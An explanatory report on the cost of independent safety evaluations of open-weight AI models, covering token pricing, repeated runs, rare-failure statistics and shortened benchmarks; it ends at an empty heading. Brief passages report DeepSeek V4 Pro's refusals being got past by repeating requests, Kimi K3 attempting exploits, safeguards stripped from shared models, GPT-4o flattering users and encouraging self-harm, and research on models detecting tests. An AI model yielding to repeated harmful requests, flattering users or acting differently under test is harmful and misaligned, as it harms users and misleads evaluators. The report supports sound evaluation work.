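# Compute and Cost Barriers for Independent Evaluators of Open-Weight AI Models

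## Open-weight models and the people who test them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights on private servers and sell access. Evaluators can usually start testing the safety of an open-weight model without asking the developer, but they still need computing power. For the largest models, that costs enough to limit who can run a test and how thorough it can be.

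### What weights are and how a model runs

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as layers of small processing units joined by connections, and a weight as the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). The result is a very large set of numbers, 2.8 trillion of them for Kimi K3 according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

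An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, because developers often release the weights without the training data or training code. An evaluator who downloads the weights may therefore not know which texts the model was trained on. If those texts included the test questions, the model's score may be too high, and the download will contain no record of the overlap.

Running a trained model is called inference. A program called an inference engine loads the weights into GPU memory and splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, and the engine picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Longer output therefore costs more. Reasoning models add to the cost by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents add far more. An agent is a model that works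 through a long task with tools, inside a program called a scaffold. In tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at attacking a simulated company network.

### From test item to reported figure

GPQA-Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The evaluation harness, the software that administers the test, puts each question and its options into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, finds the chosen letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported an accuracy of 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

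Few tests are that simple to score. When a question has no single right answer, a second model, called the judge model, grades the reply against written criteria, and someone has to compare a sample of its grades with human grades. When answers vary from run to run, the evaluator asks the question several times and must decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its expected score is 20% if the evaluator averages over attempts and about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if the evaluator counts the task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds. Both numbers are legitimate, but a reader who sees only "the score" cannot tell which one was reported.

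Other choices also affect the figure. CAISI reports that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. A percentage can mean either the share of the test questions that the model got right or an estimate of the share it would get right among all questions of that kind. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, have worked out this distinction statistically. People usually want the estimate, which has a wider margin of error.

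*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for third-party evaluators, meaning people or organizations that test a model they did not develop. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends writing down what the test should measure before choosing a benchmark, adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting results only from another, and trying a few items before paying for the full run. Evaluators should also keep and read the complete logs, since an average score can obscure a formatting error or a string of refusals.

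### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

Safety evaluations measure different things and are easy to confuse. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to get its best work, a process called elicitation. For instance, CAISI's PortBench requires a model to rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

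A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections stop it from helping with something harmful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. Propensity evaluations test how a model tends to behave when it could behave otherwise. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, gave highly censored answers in Chinese and relatively uncensored answers in English.

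A refusal to write an exploit counts as a success in a safeguard test but scores zero in a capability test. For that reason, UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed American models in the Kimi K3 comparison with their system-level safeguards switched off. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. An evaluator with the budget for only one attempt per task would have rated the model both safer and less capable than it was.

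### Four ways to run an open-weight model

Evaluators who own their hardware pay for machines, electricity and skilled staff. They control everything from the copy of the weights to the inference engine, and can see everything except what the developer never released, such as the training data. Those who rent GPUs from a cloud company pay by the GPU-hour, including hours spent loading and debugging. They have almost the same control over the software, but cannot see the condition of the physical machines or count on them being available next month. Evaluators who use another company's hosted API, a paid service that runs the model and returns its output, pay by the token. They control the prompt and whatever settings the host exposes, but cannot see how the host has stored the weights, which engine it uses or whether it filters the traffic. The developer's own API charges and works in much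 the same way, but evaluators cannot see whether the model behind it matches the published weights, and the developer runs the service used to test its own model.

Testing still costs money when evaluators own or rent hardware. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) says that in security work, open weights replace API fees with the costs of computing, engineering, maintenance and validation. Organisations without GPUs can download smaller versions that run on ordinary servers, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says of poorer countries. This only partly helps evaluators, because a smaller version is a different model, and its refusals or hacking skill may be weak evidence of how the large one behaves.

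Hosted routes are cheaper to start with, but it is harder to be sure that the results reflect the model itself. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider. A host might use quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, or allow only shorter prompts. Evaluators who run the model themselves can also degrade it by accident, through a bug in the engine or a wrong prompt template. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 GPUs with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty setup.

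Licences also affect the choice of route. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot requires certain companies offering Kimi K3 as a service to sign a separate agreement, but exempts purely internal use. Moonshot therefore keeps some control over who may host the model for others, but much less over a laboratory that runs it on its own machines.

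### Who does the testing

Government institutes have the broadest resources. AISI has 96 cybersecurity tasks in addition to its simulated networks, and CAISI has unpublished test sets that developers cannot train on. Both institutes also obtained versions of closed models with the safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers do not get.

Non-profits are a second group. RAND, an American research institution, reviews how developers test their models, and Epoch AI combines scores from 39 benchmarks into a single capability index. Commercial evaluators work for paying clients, who may have a specific question, such as whether a hiring tool overlooks good candidates. University groups build many of the tests that other evaluators run. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, developed ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark in the Kimi K3 assessment. Academics also use the weights heavily.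 *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, identified more than 250 publications whose use of open models required access to the weights. Individuals tend to work with a desktop machine and a hosted API, and pay for the work themselves.

Comparable budgets for these groups are hard to find, so any ranking by wealth is partly guesswork, though the general pattern is clear enough. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists hardware and expertise among the barriers for researchers who want to use open-weight models, and identifies cheap hosted output and free, publicly supported services as partial remedies. The International Network expects third-party evaluators to often be short of resources, but it doesn't say which steps they should drop first or whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as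 good practice.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the American institute CAISI, recommends automatically scored benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations that lack time, expertise or money. The advice is sensible, but as the network's guide warns, automating pulls evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. This will affect the poorest evaluators most.

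### Why outside tests matter here

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders soon found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies already in circulation. Developers also cannot monitor how people use those copies or stop them from training the safeguards away. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards.

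Much therefore depends on what the developer checked before release, and practice varies widely. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for additional safety testing and examined versions it had retrained for harmful use. Other developers publish far less. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports significant disparities in safety practice and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 37 model families met all their criteria for testing such releases. Government review does not reliably make up for missing developer tests. The voluntary American programme apparently excludes open-weight models, which MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

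Developers' own results can also overstate a model's capabilities. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which had committed to its benchmarks in advance, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier.

Testing an open-weight model after release can still help companies decide whether to build on it and give defenders warning, although it comes too late to prevent the release and nobody can recall the weights. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail frontier closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, and it treats that interval as preparation time. Evaluators also benefit because nobody can alter or retire a downloaded copy, so a second group can repeat the test years later on exactly the same model, which a closed API rarely allows.

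### Scale, rigor and independence

The value of an outside evaluation depends on its scale, rigor and independence. Scale is the number of models, test items and repeats, and the length of each agent run. Rigor is whether the result is correct for the model named and the property claimed. Independence is a matter of degree, and depends on how much the developer or anyone else can influence or stop the test. For example, CAISI has no stake in DeepSeek's sales, but it belongs to a government that regards China as a rival in AI.

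The number of attempts can affect even a yes-or-no finding. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If the institutes had made only five of those attempts, they would have had a 50% chance of missing the success and reporting that the model could not complete the attack.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to trade the size of a test against its rigor. For example, suppose a university group has $200 and a large pool of questions (the prices here are invented). It could ask 2,000 questions through a hosted API at 10 cents each, or 500 on rented GPUs at 40 cents each, a price that includes setting up the developer's recommended software and checking the results against published scores. If the model gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±2 percentage points through the API and ±4 on the rented GPUs. But if the API host has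 compressed the weights and this lowers the model's score by five points, the larger test gives a narrow interval around the wrong number, and the group can't detect the error from its own data.

The developer might offer the group $2,000 of free credit on its own API, which would let the group ask every question several times. But the developer would then control which model the group saw and whether it could continue testing.

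## What one evaluation costs

Real prices vary far more than the 10 and 40 cents in that example. Running an open-weight model on a small agent benchmark can cost less than a dollar, while running one closed model on 50 coding tasks cost about $1,790. Most of the difference comes from a few quantities.

### The cost formula

An evaluator who pays by the token can estimate the bill in advance:

cost = items × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token + judging + tool environments + staff time

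Items are the questions or tasks in the test, and repeats are the number of times the model attempts each one. Input tokens (the text given to the model) and output tokens (the text it generates) need separate entries because hosts charge more for output. Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested it in July.

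The figures in *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks for agents, are detailed enough to check the formula. There are 40 tasks with five attempts at each. A full run used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens, or 49,500 and 1,500 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic, costs $5 and $25 per million tokens, so the bill would be:

40 × 5 × (0.0495 × $5 + 0.0015 × $25) = $57

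On hosted open-weight models, the same number of tokens costs between $0.78 and $2.98.

About 97% of those tokens were input, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. When a model writes at length, output accounts for most of the cost. Kimi K3 wrote about 132 million tokens to complete the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which comes to $1,980 at $15 per million. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (Taboga, 2026) reports a total cost of $2,437.

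Discounts can lower the total substantially. Moonshot charges 90% less for cached input, which is text its servers have recently processed. This helps agents most because they keep resending the same text. Providers also commonly halve the price for evaluators who submit requests in bulk and wait for the answers. One experiment in *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a study of whether models can tell that they are being tested, would cost $1,763 at list prices and $882 with the bulk discount. Bulk submission suits single questions and judging, but not agents, which need each reply before they take the next step.

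*PlaylistEval* (2026), which tests how well models judge very long videos, reports the cost of running the same 630 comparisons through a hosted API and on a local GPU. Kimi K2.6, run through the API, used 46.2 million tokens and cost $68.60. Google's open-weight Gemma-4-26B-A4B, run locally on an Nvidia H200, took 3.9 hours and cost $15.50 at $4 an hour. Gemma is a much smaller model, so the difference doesn't show that running models locally is generally cheaper. These figures also cover only the main run, and every further experiment needed another pass.

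The model under test may account for only a small part of the spending. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who argues with the tested model over 228 conversations, and a judge model grades the results. Testing Kimi K2 cost $19.74, including $16.13 for the simulated user, $2.67 for Kimi K2 itself and $0.94 for the judge. Free access to Kimi K2 would have saved only 14%. The judge was cheap because it read each conversation once. The judge in *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning research, checks every requirement on a long list separately and costs about $66 per paper.

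Agents also need virtual machines, browsers and sometimes separate GPUs. Occasionally the test materials cost more than the computing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark that would require unpublished software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

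Staff time is the least documented cost. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) estimate that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. An engineer's pay for a week is more than most of the API bills they report. Mistakes also cost money. The group spent about $1,000 testing models with an agent from the official repository of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the results after discovering that the agent's prompt contained examples from the test set.

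### What published evaluations have cost

The best-known early cost figures are for HELM, Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which covered 30 models and 42 test scenarios in 2022. The EvalEval Coalition, which works on evaluation methods, reviewed them in its cost survey, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). API fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model, and open models needed 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each. The total cost was roughly $100,000.

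HELM was expensive mainly because it was broad. Reasoning models then raised the cost of each answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that in 2025 Artificial Analysis spent $109 to run GPT-4o through a group of popular benchmarks and $2,767 to run OpenAI's reasoning model o1 through the same group. The reasoning model produced eight times as many tokens, and each token cost more.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is the most detailed public account of what agent evaluations cost. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. The EvalEval survey gives this as the cost of 81 combinations of model and benchmark, but Kapoor and colleagues analysed 142, because they tried some models at two reasoning settings and some benchmarks with two scaffolds.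 The cost per combination was therefore lower than a count of 81 would give.

The average also covers tests with very different costs. One pass through ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites, cost more than $450.

The cost range is even wider for GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. In the HAL paper, one pass through its 165 public questions cost between $7.80 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $1,686 with Claude Opus 4. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a maximum of $2,829 in later leaderboard data. That pass used OpenAI's o3 and got 28.5% of the questions right, compared with 32.7% for the $7.80 Gemini 2.0 Flash pass.

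The cost of an evaluation depends partly on the scaffold. Evaluating DeepSeek V3 on GAIA cost $29 with one scaffold, and the model scored 36.4%. With another, it cost $77 and the model scored 28.5%. An evaluator who chooses a scaffold badly can pay more than twice as much and underestimate the model.

PaperBench is more expensive because each task is a research project. The agent has to replicate 20 papers from scratch, with 12 hours of GPU time for each. The EvalEval survey puts the agent's API use at about $8,000 with o1 and the judging at $1,320, for a total of about $9,500 including GPU time. An open-weight model whose tokens cost a tenth as much would reduce only the agent's API cost, to about $800, and judging would become the largest expense. OpenAI also offers Code-Dev, a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200 in total.

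In some tests the agent has to train models of its own, and no API can replace those GPUs. The survey gives three examples, converted at $2.50 per hour for an Nvidia H100 and $1.50 for the older A10:

- RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, gives an agent up to eight hours on each of seven AI research problems. A single pass takes 56 to 336 H100-hours, or $140 to $840.
- MLE-bench, from OpenAI, has 75 data-science competitions that run for 24 hours each. The 1,800 A10-hours cost $2,700, and API fees for o1-preview bring one pass to about $5,500.
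- The Well, a collection of physics simulations, tests scientific models and not chatbots. Evaluating one new design means training it 80 times, which takes 960 H100-hours and costs about $2,400.

RE-Bench is cheap for what it measures, at least for a single pass, and its results are directly relevant to whether AI can speed up AI research. But a lower price per token for the tested model doesn't reduce the GPU bill.

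### What open-weight models cost to test

Most of the high costs above are for closed models. The HAL data also include several open-weight models, and the table compares them with expensive closed models on the same benchmark and scaffold. Costs are for one pass at September 2025 prices, with accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing 45 papers) | DeepSeek V3.1: $13 (20%) | Claude Opus 4.1: $412 (51%) |
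| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 coding tasks) | DeepSeek V3: $12 (24%) | Claude Opus 4.1: $1,790 (54%) |
| GAIA (165 questions) | DeepSeek V3: $29 (36%) | Claude Opus 4, high reasoning: $666 (65%) |
| Online Mind2Web (300 web tasks) | DeepSeek V3: $215 (32%) | Claude Sonnet 4: $1,577 (40%) |

The closed models cost between 7 and 150 times as much, although the coding figures ignore discounts for cached input. Token prices explain a lot of the gap, but probably not all of it, because an agent that gives up early also uses few tokens. DeepSeek R1 cost only $4 on the coding tasks and solved none of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher accuracy went with higher token use on six of the nine benchmarks, so open-weight models may become more expensive to test as they improve.

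The cost of running the same evaluation varies widely between models. Taboga lists the cost of the full Intelligence Index as $712 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, $2,437 for Kimi K3, $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis paid $0.94 per task for Kimi K3, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An evaluator could therefore test DeepSeek V4 Pro more than 20 times for the price of testing Kimi K3 once. Kimi K3 is also slow. At its measured speed of 33 tokens per second, writing 132 million tokens one answer at a time would take about 46 days, so an evaluator has to send many requests at once.

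Strong results don't always require an expensive model. On CTI-REALM, a test of whether agents can write rules for detecting cyberattacks, GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 at $2 a run, while Grok-4.6 scored 0.71 at $28 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 at $50. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) notes that such results require giving the model enough turns to finish its work.

Some published comparisons make open-weight models look free by leaving out the cost of the GPUs they run on. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-management tasks and listed the cost of three self-hosted open-weight models as "n/a" because there was no per-token charge.

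### Repeats and reliability

Repeating a test shows how much a score varies by chance, but each repeat costs as much as the first run. Running everything in HAL eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The random error in an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so spending eight times as much would reduce it by a factor of about 2.8. Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations once, citing cost.

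The cost of repeating an evaluation is much less of an obstacle with cheap models. Eight passes through CORE-Bench Hard would cost about $34 with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at HAL's price of $4.21 per pass. With Claude Opus 4.1 they would cost about $3,300.

Measuring consistency also requires repeated runs. The EvalEval survey cites a τ-bench result in which an agent solved 60% of tasks on an average attempt but only 25% of tasks on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would solve only 1.7% of them all eight times (0.6⁸). The much higher 25% means that the agent solves some tasks reliably and often fails others.

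Newer agents are more consistent, but their results still vary between runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best system in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, averaged 85.5% over three rounds and solved 78.2% of the tasks in all three. It passed 480 tasks in each of the second and third rounds, but 30 individual results changed between them, 15 from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail.

A company that wants an agent to handle refunds cares whether it succeeds on every attempt, but for someone worried about cyberattacks, one success in eight may be enough to cause harm. An evaluator can check for both using the same logs, as long as they paid for repeated runs and kept the results for each task.

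Extra runs do not remove every kind of error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reanalysed 30,859 agent runs from HAL and another collection, the Harbor Index. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one benchmark, their formula is:

reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variation from lasting differences between models. T arises because different tasks are hard for different models, S arises because different scaffolds suit different models, and R is the remaining variation. The test uses t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and R/(t × s) towards zero but does not change S/s. If M and S were equal and the evaluator had two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, however many tasks the evaluator added.

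In the real data, adding unlimited similar tasks would have improved reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Eight repeats of one benchmark are therefore probably a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to rank models in general. They make more sense for someone who needs to know how a particular agent behaves.

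### Rare failures and small differences

Many safety questions concern rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no such failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, an evaluator can rule out failure rates above roughly 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or roughly $5,500 at HAL's average of $1.84 per run.

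The price depends heavily on the task. At the open-weight prices for *CFAgentBench*, 3,000 attempts would cost between $12 and $45. At the $36 per task that Claude Opus 4.1 cost on the coding benchmark, the same number would cost about $107,000. AISI's simulated network attacks use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If nearly all of those tokens were input, a full-length attempt with Kimi K3 would cost about $30 with caching throughout and $300 with none. Many organisations could afford ten such attempts, but 3,000 would cost between $90,000 and $900,000.

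Even 3,000 runs may not be enough to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the upper bound on that rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the evaluator would need some 4,700 runs to keep the bound below 0.1%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail at least once in 3,000 runs 78% of the time. The runs also have to represent the situations that matter. Repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each can bound the failure rate in those scenarios, but it provides little evidence about the rate in a new one.

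Comparing two rates takes a different calculation. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a change to a model has raised its failure rate from 4% to 8%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each version is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing 4% from 8% takes about 550 runs per version, or 1,100 in total, which comes to roughly $2,000 at HAL's average cost per run. Distinguishing 4% from 6% takes about 1,860 runs per version and costs nearly $7,000 in total. The largest benchmark in HAL has 307 tasks, so running each version once on every task gives too few runs for either comparison. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

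### Which tests are out of reach

The EvalEval survey describes cost as an "accountability barrier", meaning that academics, journalists and government safety institutes are limited by money before technical ability. It supports this mostly with prices. Without these groups' budgets, it is impossible to say how many of them cannot afford an evaluation, but the published accounts allow a rough check.

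Government institutes are the least convincing example of evaluators that cannot afford to run tests. According to the survey, AISI has scaled agent tests to millions of steps, which suggests it can pay for tokens. Money may still limit how many models it covers or how often it repeats a test.

Kapoor and colleagues had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, support from Princeton and API credits from OpenAI. They still skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and they ran most other tests only once. A university department without grants has little chance of doing better. It could probably afford to run one agent on the main HAL benchmarks, for which Ndzomga calculates a median cost of about $800, but a PaperBench comparison of six models with three repeats would cost over $150,000.

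Evaluators of closed models face limits that money alone doesn't remove. When the HAL group ran its tests, Anthropic capped spending by default at $5,000 a month, even at its highest tier. Testers also told Axios that they often share a single connection to an unreleased model and quickly reach its usage limit. With open weights, an evaluator can switch hosts or rent more GPUs.

An individual with $50 can still do useful work on an open-weight model. The sycophancy test cost less than $20 with Kimi K2. Tests of safeguards are often cheap too, because a model can refuse or comply in a single reply. The safety suite in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, is relatively large, with 16,458 judged answers per model. At 1,000 tokens per answer, the output would cost about $72 at GLM-5.2's price of $4.40 per million tokens and $247 at Kimi K3's price, excluding the cost of judging.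 Long reasoning could make this several times more expensive, but a random sample of 3,000 answers would still be affordable.

Cost is therefore a barrier to long agent tasks, tests that train models and nearly anything that needs thousands of expensive runs. The barrier is low for short tests of refusals, bias or flattery. The expensive tests include those that give the best evidence on whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or do AI research without help.

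Sharing results would spread the cost. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format and a public store with more than 200,000 results, some with the model's answer to each question. A group that finds the run it needs there can spend its money on new questions instead of repeating it. However, the group also inherits any errors in the original run. For example, anyone who had reused HAL's first τ-bench results would have been relying on a run with leaked test questions.

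## What is lost when an evaluation is cut to fit a budget

An evaluator who can't afford a full test can use fewer tasks, make fewer attempts at each or stop each attempt sooner. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it made five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks and allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The test could therefore use at most 875 million tokens, and halving any of the three numbers would roughly halve that maximum.

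Each cut would weaken the conclusions in a different way, though. With 35 tasks, AISI could have missed a skill that shows up in only a few of them. With two or three attempts at each task, it would have known less about whether the model succeeds reliably or by luck. With 1.25 million tokens per attempt, the model might have failed tasks it could have solved with more tokens, and adding tasks or attempts under the same limit would not have revealed the mistake.

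Cutting repeats mainly adds random error, which an evaluator can calculate in advance. But money spent on repeats can't be spent on longer attempts. When AISI evaluated Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, it based its results for three earlier models on 15 runs per model up to 10 million tokens, but only five per model up to 100 million.

### Asking fewer questions

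Exam designers use item response theory (IRT) to compare students who answered different questions, and AI evaluators use it to estimate a model's score on questions they never asked. In the version that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes, each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model answers correctly is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

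A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

For example, suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and earlier models' results put their difficulties at −2, 0 and 2. An evaluator asks a new model 30 medium questions and it gets 22 right. The ability that best fits this result is about 1. The formula then predicts that the model would correctly answer 95% of the easy questions, 73% of the medium ones and 27% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. With only 30 answers, the 95% range for the overall score is wide, from about 53% to 77%. The estimate also assumes that the same questions are hard for the new model as for earlier ones.

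Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, used a more flexible version of IRT, in which a model has several abilities and each question draws on them to different degrees. They collected the results of 395 models on public benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Using three-quarters of the models, they estimated the properties of every question, sorted similar questions into 100 groups and picked one question to represent each group. They then estimated the remaining models' scores from their answers to those 100 questions, weighting each answer by the size of its group and using IRT to predict their other answers.

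Estimates from 100 carefully selected questions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. In one set of 99 models, only one estimate was off by more than 4 points. A random sample of 100 questions would be off by about 4 points on average for a model that gets half the questions right, so careful selection roughly halves the error. The evaluator also pays for only 1/140 as many questions as the full exam contains.

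The method only works if someone has already run many models on the whole test. This is true of popular public benchmarks, but not of a new or private safety test. Maia Polo and colleagues also expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but get complicated ones right, and for models far more capable than those in the original data.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) had the narrower aim of finding a model's place in a ranking. Its procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests the model on a sample of 20 examples. If the model clearly belongs near the bottom, the test stops. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set, so only the strongest models take the full test. On seven models not used to design the procedure, it gave nearly the same ranks as Stanford's full HELM benchmark. It often used a hundredth of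 the computing or less, and at best a two-hundredth.

Even with the full benchmark, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places when Perlitz and colleagues drew a different sample of questions. Removing whole subject areas hurt the ranking's reliability more than removing questions within them, so an evaluator with a small budget should generally ask a few questions in every area.

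### Why agent tests are harder to shrink

Savings of this size disappear when each question is a long agent task. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the best method so far is Ndzomga's, which keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time. This cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking.

IRT explains why those tasks are the most useful. In CAISI's version of the formula, the information that one answer gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and less than 0.05 at 5%, so a task that almost every agent fails reveals little about which agent is better.

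Agent benchmarks also have fewer tasks to cut. An exam with 14,000 questions can lose more than 99% of them, but a benchmark with 50 tasks is already small, and each remaining task still needs a full run. For tests in which the agent trains models, the EvalEval survey found no general way to reduce the cost without measuring less.

Filtering by past results is also risky in safety work. The hardest tasks, such as turning a software flaw into complete control of a machine, are often the ones that earlier agents nearly always failed. The filter drops these tasks because they add little to a ranking, but a new model solving one may be the most important result of the evaluation.

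### Why a correct ranking can hide a rare danger

A short test can rank two models correctly and still give a poor estimate of how often either one behaves dangerously. Suppose an evaluator has 14,000 harmful requests. Model A complies with 28 of them (0.2%) and Model B with 140 (1%). The evaluator can only afford to send 100 requests, chosen at random. Model A will refuse all 100 about 82% of the time, and Model B about 37%. There is a 30% chance that both models refuse every request and look perfectly safe.

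If Model B complies once and Model A never does, the ranking is correct, but the evaluator still knows little about Model A's compliance rate. A hundred refusals in a row are consistent with a rate of up to about 3%, which is 15 times Model A's true rate of 0.2%. An average error of 2 percentage points is small for a model that scores 70% on an exam, but it is ten times Model A's true compliance rate.

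Choosing the questions with IRT could make this worse. Suppose all earlier models refused the same 13,000 requests. Their results would give the method no way to distinguish between these requests, and in the extreme case it would use one to represent all 13,000. If a new model complies with 28 of them because of a gap in its safety training, the chosen request will almost certainly not be among the 28, and the estimate would count all 13,000 as refused.

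Short versions of benchmarks are much better for measuring general ability than for finding rare failures. An evaluator could measure ability with a short benchmark and spend the savings on testing the model on a large random sample of harmful requests.

### Stopping an attempt too soon

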